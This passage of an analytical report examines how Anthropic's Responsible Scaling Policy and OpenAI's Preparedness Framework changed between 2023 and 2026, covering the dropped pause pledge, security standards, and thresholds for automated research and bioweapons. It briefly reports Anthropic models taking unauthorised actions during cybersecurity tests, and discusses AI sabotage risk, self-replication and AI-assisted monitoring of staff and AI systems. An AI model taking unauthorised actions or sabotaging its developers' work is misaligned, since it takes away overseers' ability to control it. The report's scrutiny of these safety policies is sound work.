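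Karnofsky's main complaint is that the old policy created bad incentives. It implied that models above its higher thresholds would need protection from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or diverting so much effort to security that the effect would be similar. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company". He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

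Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have alarmed anyone. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little biological risk. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects a long "grey zone" like this, in which a company can neither rule out a danger nor convince others of it. He thinks a company that paused at the start of that period would look as if it were raising a false alarm.

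The incentive problem is real, but Anthropic could have reduced it by keeping the pause and letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under the old policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that decision, even though they stood to lose from a pause. Karnofsky would probably still have objected to keeping the pause, because he thinks a unilateral pause would usually be a mistake even if the judge were honest. His case for dropping the commitment therefore depends on whether stopping alone does any good, since the distorted incentives are a reason to change who decides.

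The timing fits his account reasonably well. He says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, and that leaving it until the last moment would have sent a much worse signal. Anthropic did change the rule before a model triggered it, but by then it could see that one might. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have required a written safety case and ASL-3 security. Anthropic already had that security, so crossing the threshold would not in itself have forced a pause. The higher threshold required security that Anthropic did not expect to achieve in time.

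### What Anthropic added

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish more. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and begins its analysis with the danger of sabotage by AI systems. In these reports Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, it needs approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board.

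The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments", but says it will grade itself openly and try not to lower a goal just because it has failed to reach it. Karnofsky thinks this kind of target works better than the threat of a pause. He credits the old RSP with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for biological weapons, which took co-operation from many teams with other priorities. He thinks the work got done because the company had declared an ambitious but achievable goal, and anyone who held it up would be embarrassed. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the first Roadmap goals by launching its ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. These results are weak evidence of how the company will treat a goal that conflicts with a product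 launch.

External review is the weakest of the additions. Version 3.0 requires it only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Karnofsky says the requirement is narrow because few organisations can do this work and Anthropic did not want to promise something it might regret. He also says that Anthropic had already voluntarily begun an external review of the first report, and that he would have preferred a somewhat lower threshold.

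Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, added that Anthropic could still pause in circumstances that Appendix A does not cover. The current wording is that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic described this as a clarification, which is fair because a company can pause without a policy that permits it, but the wording does not require Anthropic to pause.

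Version 3.2, released later that month, tightened oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an external review of any Risk Report, must approve the reviewers, and receives regular briefings. Version 3.3 mostly revised the threshold for novel biological weapons.

The July update, version 3.4, tightened one disclosure requirement and loosened another. Anthropic must now disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. But it no longer has to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributes this change to its growth and the sensitivity of some material. Staff are among the few people who could notice a misleading public report, so a smaller audience weakens that check, though 200 is still many potential objectors. In version 3.0, "separate internal reviewers"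 were to comment on each report, whereas version 3.4 has Anthropic seek "comprehensive internal feedback", a small change that drops the word "separate" without explanation.

### Was the pledge ever binding?

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic had always been free to revise the RSP and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. METR's original proposal also contained such an exception. It suggested that a company might continue scaling if others' recklessness left no alternative, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky also says that a voluntary pause by the industry was never a core goal. He accepts, however, that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had irrevocably bound itself, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

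The claim that the pledge was always conditional is too strong. The exception in version 1.0 of the policy was for an emergency involving a bad actor, and Anthropic widened it to cover ordinary rivals only in October 2024. In version 3.0, Anthropic also wrote that the old policy had committed it to acceptable risk levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which fits badly with the idea that everyone should have read the pledge as conditional.

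Several readers replied to Karnofsky that the impression had come from Anthropic's staff. One recalled employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company to the mast, and that outsiders should hold it to that. This reader wrote that the employees had mentioned the policy might change as Anthropic learned more, but never that it depended on what other companies did. Another reader said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky answered that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom, and could not recall coming across such assurances himself.

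These are recollections of private conversations, without names or transcripts, and the reader who made the most detailed complaint was a critic of the company. But they deserve some weight because they match the public record. Anthropic put the commitment in the opening lines of its policy and the exception in a footnote. In 2024, it reported small breaches of its own rules, including finishing a set of evaluations three days late. Disclosing such minor breaches gave people reason to think that it regarded its larger promises as binding. Karnofsky, who best understood the policy as flexible, was not working at Anthropic when it made the commitments, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

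A defender of Anthropic in the same discussion argued that the RSP did make clear when the company would pause, and that whether Anthropic might later amend the RSP was a separate question. The critic replied that nobody has committed to anything if they can change the commitment at will. That goes too far, since the change took Karnofsky a year of work and lost Anthropic a good deal of trust. Many people seem to have understood the pledge to mean that Anthropic would stop even if its leaders had come to think that stopping was a mistake. It did not bind the company that strongly, but breaking or changing it did have consequences.

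Williams and Freund initially had a rather negative view of version 3.0 but came to see it more positively. They worried that without the pledge Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible public warning, and they doubted that a Risk Report could have the same effect. They changed their view partly because of the new transparency and partly because they compared Anthropic's options. Anthropic could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind; keep the pledge and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding; or drop the pledge and explain why. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

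That reasoning supports the decision in February 2026 but does not excuse the earlier impression, which Williams and Freund themselves say Anthropic failed to correct. Anthropic also had a fourth option: it could have published the new system as its plan for the day it invoked the escape clause and kept the pledge until then. Karnofsky concedes that this would not obviously have been wrong. He rejected it mainly because it would have given staff two incompatible sets of priorities, and because he expected that invoking the clause would cause no alarm.

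Williams and Freund still criticize Anthropic for setting its own goals, grading its own progress and choosing its own redactions. They think it could have made some commitments without waiting for any rival, such as a minimum number of staff for safety work. They also think that a company which blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation, and they fear that others will copy the retreat without adopting the Risk Reports.

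The rewrite itself does not fit this report's definition of safety-washing well, because Anthropic announced the change, named what it was giving up and published its reasoning. The charge is stronger for the period from October 2024 to February 2026, when Anthropic continued to present the RSP as a commitment not to train or deploy unsafe models, although a footnote let it lower its safeguards if a rival was careless. Under the US FTC's policy on deception, accurate small print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline. The documents and the readers' accounts do not establish whether Anthropic intended the difference between the commitment it presented and the footnote.

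### The November statement and the training delay

Anthropic did pause some work in 2026, though the RSP did not require it to. After its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, it paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some higher-risk training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI also paused some work. These pauses were brief, partial responses to particular incidents.

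On November 18, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cite the company's decision to drop its pause commitment. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, so they probably do not agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

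Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no security incident had prompted the decision. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable.

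The delay probably began before the statement it seems to answer. The critical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on October 26, already disclosed a decision to delay training a new model "for more than a month". The disclosure makes it more likely that the delay is genuine, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Still, outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see the new training run begin. The commentary also points out that Anthropic released new models on September 22 and November 9, so the delay affected a future product. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this may not reflect investors' views of the delay, because an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

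Under version 2.2, outsiders knew beforehand that Anthropic should stop training if a new model became as capable as one whose weights it could not adequately protect, and that it could resume once it met the security standard. The November delay is a weaker replacement because it had no such published trigger, and Anthropic alone will decide when it has done enough. A pledge is mainly useful when a company would rather not keep it, so a delay that Anthropic's leaders wanted, at a length they chose, is weak evidence of how they would act when they did not want to delay.

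The delay counts against the broadest version of Anthropic's case for dropping the pledge. Kaplan had said that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead, yet Anthropic delayed without requiring any competitor to do the same. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in an industry where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is evidently able to show some restraint on its own and thinks it worthwhile. Karnofsky's narrower objection still stands, because he was worried about a pause that might last years. The old pledge may never have slowed Anthropic this much. In the best-known case where it required stronger safeguards, in May 2025, Anthropic was able to switch them on.

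Amodei still opposes a general pause in AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He now wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. His proposal is consistent with the collective action argument and partly provides the advocacy that Williams and Freund found lacking. It resembles the rule that Anthropic dropped in February, but would apply to every frontier developer, and a regulator would decide whether each had complied.

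## Anthropic's changing thresholds for security and automated research

Anthropic's old pause commitment applied when a model's abilities outgrew the company's safeguards, so its force depended on how much protection Anthropic counted as secure and how much ability it counted as dangerous. The company has revised both definitions several times since 2024. Most of the changes were a few words in a footnote or table, and some made the requirements stricter while others made them looser.

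### Which thieves the security standard must stop

Security here means protecting the model weights from theft. The ASL-3 Security Standard, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), requires the company to be "highly protected" against most attackers. These include hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state hackers whose attacks are broad and untargeted. The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic excluded them on the grounds that further tests should confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous.

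Until version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only one kind of employee, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excludes all "sophisticated" insiders, a misleading term because Anthropic defines it by access rather than skill. It covers anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access.

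| Employee who tries to steal the weights | Before version 2.2 | From version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter with no access to those systems | Covered | Covered |
| An engineer who can request access and wants to sell the weights to a gang | Covered | Excluded |
| A highly skilled engineer with the same access who works for a foreign intelligence service | Excluded | Excluded |

The main text still lists employees among the attackers Anthropic must stop. The exception for the employees best placed to carry out an attack appears only in a footnote.

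When the change took effect, all of Anthropic's models were still under the weaker ASL-2 standard. Eight days later, on May 22, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

Anthropic called the change a minor revision and justified it separately for each of the two dangers that ASL-3 security addresses. It thought biological weapons became a serious risk when many people could use an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to make this possible. It also thought employees added little to this risk because few of them could steal the weights. The other danger was an AI system sabotaging Anthropic's work from within, which does not require theft.

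The second reason is sound, but the first is weaker. Having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely but doesn't reduce the harm if one happens. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, but nobody can recall weights that an engineer has posted online, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

This change loosened the standard, though Anthropic disclosed it in the changelog and published a marked-up comparison. The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic could not meet the old standard and rewrote it just before it had to comply, but its published documents do not settle the matter. The company may well have had good controls on these engineers, since its non-binding plans from 2024 included requiring several people to authorise access to the weights and planting fake weights to catch thieves. But after version 2.2, it no longer had to show that such controls would work against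 the engineers.

Six weeks earlier, version 2.1 had dropped a promise to design the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic built models at the level below. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels. One reader worried at the time that this could begin a series of small changes through which the company escaped its rules.

### RAND's Level 4 becomes a recommendation

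Anthropic's safety levels are easy to confuse with the five security levels (SLs) in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American think tank RAND. RAND defined each SL by the strongest attackers a company could probably keep out.

| RAND level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
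| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

RAND counts insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, so a company can meet Anthropic's ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's SL3.

Anthropic always left protection against determined states for later. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would need at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic described as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic also expected to require ASL-4 for models with the most dangerous weapons abilities, but had not yet written the ASL-4 standard.

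Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) names a clearer target, security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but only as a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to reach it alone. Its own plan at the most dangerous level is to fund ambitious research into better security. This loosened the policy by replacing a required standard, though a vague one, with an aspiration. Anthropic justifies the change with the same collective action argument it gave for dropping the pause commitment. Mowshowitz, a critic of version 3.0, describes flexibility as its fundamental design principle.

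An international agreement could lower even the recommended level of security. The level needed depends on the strongest likely attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, and developers inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats.

Anthropic recommends much stronger protection against insiders to the industry than it required of itself in May 2025. It says any developer whose models can automate the work of top research teams should show that even malicious staff with the greatest possible access, up to the chief executive, could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. This could catch the engineer whom version 2.2 did not require Anthropic to guard against, but the company does not commit to a particular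 level of protection.

### From an entry-level researcher to a doubling of progress

Anthropic also sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research, because faster research could bring every other danger sooner. Anthropic has changed the wording of this threshold three times since early 2025.

| Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | AI R&D-4: a model can do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for Anthropic. AI R&D-5: a model can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
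| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect without it |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much |

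Anthropic put the AI R&D-5 threshold at roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute in one year. Effective compute counts both the computing power used in training and improvements that get more out of it. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024, computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training added a factor of 3. Together these multiply to about 35-fold a year, so a thousandfold increase would fit about two years of progress (35 × 35) into one.

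Version 3.0 kept the threshold of compressing two years of AI progress into one but removed the threshold of automating an entry-level researcher's work. The removed threshold would have served as an earlier warning and triggered a written safety case on misaligned models. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds. It had already promised sabotage risk reports for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and the new policy gave sabotage its own threshold. These measures partly made up for the removal, but the rule on automated research itself became looser.

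### Doubled progress and doubled productivity

Some readers of version 3.0 were unsure whether "two years in one" meant doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarifies in a footnote that it means doubling AI progress.

Suppose Northlight, the invented company, normally triples its computing power each year, while its researchers make each unit of computing three times as effective. Effective compute then grows 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's own example. Because growth multiplies, two years of progress is 9 × 9 = 81-fold. For any other total:

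Years of normal progress = log(total growth) ÷ log(9)

Now Northlight's researchers get AI assistants that double their productivity. At best, they make two years' worth of improvements in one year, a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. But the assistants do not build chips, so computing power still only triples. If the researchers often have to wait for computers to run their experiments, doubled productivity may raise their output by only, say, 40%.

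| Northlight's year | Growth in computing power | Growth from research | Total | Years of normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistants | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1.0 |
| Productivity doubles, research output rises 40% | 3× | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 |
| Productivity and research output both double | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Research output triples | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2.0 |

Only the last row meets the threshold, although the middle two would also meet it if it referred to productivity.

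The two readings also lead to different conclusions at Anthropic. Staff using its best internal model in autumn 2026 rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff ratings very weak evidence because they came from casual polls on Slack. But even if staff had overestimated their productivity sixfold, it would still have doubled, slightly more than the estimated 1.9-fold increase in the pace of capability gains.

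Specifying progress was a fair clarification, because AI R&D-5 and version 3.0 had both used that word. But version 3.1 also changed the comparison. Version 3.0 referred to the historical record of 2018 to 2024, while version 3.1 refers to how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI, which nobody can observe. This could make the threshold easier or harder to cross, depending on the estimate. Anthropic said on its update page that the edits did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it mentioned "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

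The July revision made the threshold harder to cross. Suppose good research ideas become scarcer, so that Northlight would manage only 3-fold growth a year without AI, but AI keeps growth at 9-fold. Since 9-fold growth equals two successive 3-fold gains, Northlight is progressing twice as fast as it would without AI, which is fast enough under version 3.1. To cross the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Northlight must also double the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. If that rate was 9-fold a year, it would now need 81-fold. Version 3.4 also requires that the trend seem "likely to lead" to even greater acceleration, while version 3.1 required only that it "could lead" there.

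Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI. If AI only offsets a slowdown, progress may well continue at a steady pace. This reasoning makes sense for runaway acceleration, but the threshold also determines when Anthropic recommends stronger security. A thief who stole Northlight's model would get a model that is very capable at research, whether or not Northlight's overall progress was accelerating.

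### Two answers in November 2026

Anthropic had earlier applied the threshold to Claude Opus 5, concluding in the system card that the model did not cross it and was not close to replacing the company's researchers. By autumn, the question of pace was a much closer call.

METR studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. Infobae also reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. This matters under version 3.4 because later progress looks more exceptional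 when compared with a slow period than with the fastest earlier one.

In the November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. The next day, it amended its share prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

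*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains how both statements can be true. The system card is about one model, while the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect", so a company that measures 1.9 times the normal pace today and forecasts 2.3 times for next year has met the threshold even if none of its current models has.

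Counting forecasts makes sense because the research behind an acceleration is finished by the time benchmark scores show it, so a company that waits for the scores will act late. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had recognized one acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected, and METR lists such forecasts among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

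Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 itself crossed the threshold. Anthropic's central estimate in the system card was that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28). Of 100 refits of the trend, 32 gave a factor of 2 or more. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic could not rule out a doubling and should have treated the model as having reached the threshold. He also suggests that Anthropic may have deliberately weakened the model to stay below 2, but his evidence, that METR tested an earlier version that was better at AI research, is weak.

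His main argument would have been stronger under the old policy. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. Since version 3.0, the automated research threshold has applied only when Anthropic determines that the conditions hold, so uncertainty now leaves existing safeguards in place rather than favouring stronger ones. This reversal of the burden of proof may be the most important loosening in the threshold's history. However, the old and new thresholds measure progress differently, so Mythos 5.2 would not necessarily have crossed AI R&D-5.

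People with better access than Mowshowitz also disagreed. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought after reading her colleagues' report that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. METR's review of Anthropic's August Risk Report dealt with an earlier date, July 15, a week after version 3.4 took effect. Zinner reports that METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against that conclusion. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated from the unredacted version that it was 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but readers could hardly have known from it how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

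Crossing the threshold required Anthropic only to follow its own plan for this level, not to pause or reach SL4. The plan includes the security research and logging described above, and tests of Anthropic's filters that find more jailbreaks than its bug-bounty hunters do. In the November 10 filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what the determination implied. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, had promised on November 5 to publish an analysis of where the company stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic announced a training delay later in November, but it had already disclosed the delay in October, before the determination.

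The split answer also leaves it unclear whether Anthropic must now commission outside reviews of heavily redacted Risk Reports. This requirement applies only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold. In November Anthropic based its determination on its rate of progress and did not name a model, so it could argue that the requirement does not yet apply, even though it has met the threshold.

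### The revised weapons threshold

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3, in May 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern". The revision made the threshold stricter in one way and looser in another.

In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team make and use weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. The revised wording lowers the required severity to consequences comparable to COVID-19's or worse, but the model must now replace scarce expertise. It must enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities to design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists in the world.

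A model that made a team's work on an exceptionally deadly virus much faster, but left one step that only a leading specialist could do, would cross only the old threshold. A model that guided the same team through every step of making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross only the new one. Anthropic also specified that the comparison is with a world that has only the AI models of 2023, which prevents the threshold from rising as rivals release more dangerous models.

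Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the revised threshold, and Mowshowitz agreed. In one exercise, teams of experts used the model on two tasks, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

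These results support Anthropic's decision, but Mowshowitz objects that the company has not said what result would have changed that decision. The revised threshold describes the danger more precisely than the old one, but Anthropic still decides case by case how much evidence is enough.

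## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has published two versions of its safety framework, one in December 2023 and one in April 2025. In September 2026 it released a model called Astra, which OpenAI said had reached the most dangerous level the framework describes. By then OpenAI had rewritten the rules on when it may release a model, which dangers it tracks and how it may respond to careless rivals.

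### From a risk score to a capability threshold

In the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI said it would rate models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would run the same tests on each model before and after adding safeguards, and rate it each time. It could release only models rated Medium or below after safeguards.

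In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI rates only the capability of the underlying model, so adding safeguards such as filters does not change the rating. A model crosses the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI may release a model above either threshold once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

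| Clause | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if risk after safeguards is Medium or below | At High or Critical, only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Further development | Only if risk after safeguards is High or below, apart from work that improves safety | At Critical, halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
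| Tracked dangers | Cybersecurity, the four kinds of weapon, persuasion, model autonomy | Cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, AI self-improvement |
| Careless rivals | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on certain conditions |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks the launch warrants it and testers are available |

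In its list of changes, OpenAI called rerunning the tests on the protected model a "flawed" approach. It did not explain the flaw there, but one problem is that a model trained to refuse will score badly on a weapons test, and that score reveals little about what the model would do for someone with a good jailbreak.

### One model under both versions

Suppose OpenAI has a model that can coach someone who has taken one undergraduate biology course through making a known pathogen. OpenAI trains the model to refuse, adds filters and monitors accounts. Expert testers still get the help in 5 of every 100 attempts. The monitoring catches 4 of those 5 in time, so 1 attempt in 100 succeeds unnoticed.

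| Step | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating without safeguards | High | High |
| How OpenAI checks the safeguards | It repeats the weapons tests on the protected model, looking for the worst known case | It measures how well the refusals, filters and monitoring each work |
| What the safeguards must achieve | The model may help existing experts make a known weapon, but not novices | The remaining risk must be "sufficiently" small |
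| Likely result | No release, because testers can still get help that a novice could use | Release, if OpenAI's leaders accept 1 in 100 |

Under either version, OpenAI could release the model if the testers never succeeded, and should hold it back if they succeeded half the time and nobody noticed. Version 2 is looser for a model with decent but imperfect safeguards, because it leaves the acceptable amount of risk to OpenAI's judgement, whereas version 1 described the result OpenAI had to reach.

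Version 1 also had gaps. OpenAI could count limiting access to trusted customers as a safeguard, and it never said how often testers had to succeed for a model with safeguards to still be rated High. Under Version 2, OpenAI can also count monitoring, which protects people but whose effect testers can easily miss when they repeat a test of the model.

The AI Lab Watch essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the second version "clearly better" but "underspecified". It praises OpenAI for thinking more clearly about how tests and safeguards fit together, and for covering the risk that a misaligned model causes harm while only OpenAI's staff are using it. Its main complaint about the safeguards is that OpenAI never states how confident it must be that they work, which leaves the framework without "much of a commitment".

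### Thresholds that moved both ways

OpenAI also changed what counts as High and Critical, so the same model can get a different rating under each version.

| What the model can do | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guide someone with no training through making a known biological weapon | Critical | High |
| Help an expert develop a new but weak biological threat | High | Below High |
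| Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, but not in all software | High | Critical |
| Earn money, survive and copy itself on the internet with little instruction | Critical | No threshold |
| Persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests | Critical | No threshold |

The cybersecurity change made the framework stricter. In 2023 a model counted as Critical on this test only if it could attack "all software projects", which perhaps no model would ever be able to do. In both versions, a model can also count as Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The biological changes made the framework looser, and OpenAI doesn't mention them in its list of changes.

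For biological and chemical weapons, Version 2 also uses a fixed baseline: OpenAI assesses how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic adopted a similar fixed baseline a year later.

For self-improvement, a model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it makes AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI's example is making a jump like the one from its o1 model to o3 in only four weeks, which implies that such a jump would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of progress. The two companies measure progress differently, but OpenAI would have to see a much larger acceleration before its strictest rules applied. In version 1, a model that could do AI research entirely by itself was Critical, and OpenAI's example was finding and confirming a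 single twofold gain in computing efficiency.

OpenAI moved self-replication, nuclear weapons and radiological weapons to a new list of "research categories". It promises to study these dangers but sets no High or Critical threshold for them. On nuclear weapons, it argued that much of the relevant information is classified and that building one also requires material that is very hard to get. On self-replication, it said that its account of how the harm would happen was not yet mature.

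### Severe harm and the removal of persuasion

OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The danger must have a plausible route to harm, the relevant ability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

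OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The threshold in California's SB 53 is far lower, so a cyberattack that cost $20 billion could be catastrophic under the statute but fall far short of OpenAI's definition. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

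OpenAI left persuasion off the list of risk categories in its 2025 framework. In 2023 it had described a model rated High for persuasion as one that persuades as well as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections, and a model rated Critical as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. In 2025 it wrote that persuasion does not fit its criteria and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says the company will handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

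In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion. But he argues that no social response could cope with a model at the old Critical level, and that even a High model is too dangerous for OpenAI to pass the problem to others. He adds that the purpose of such a framework is to track risks long before they become problems.

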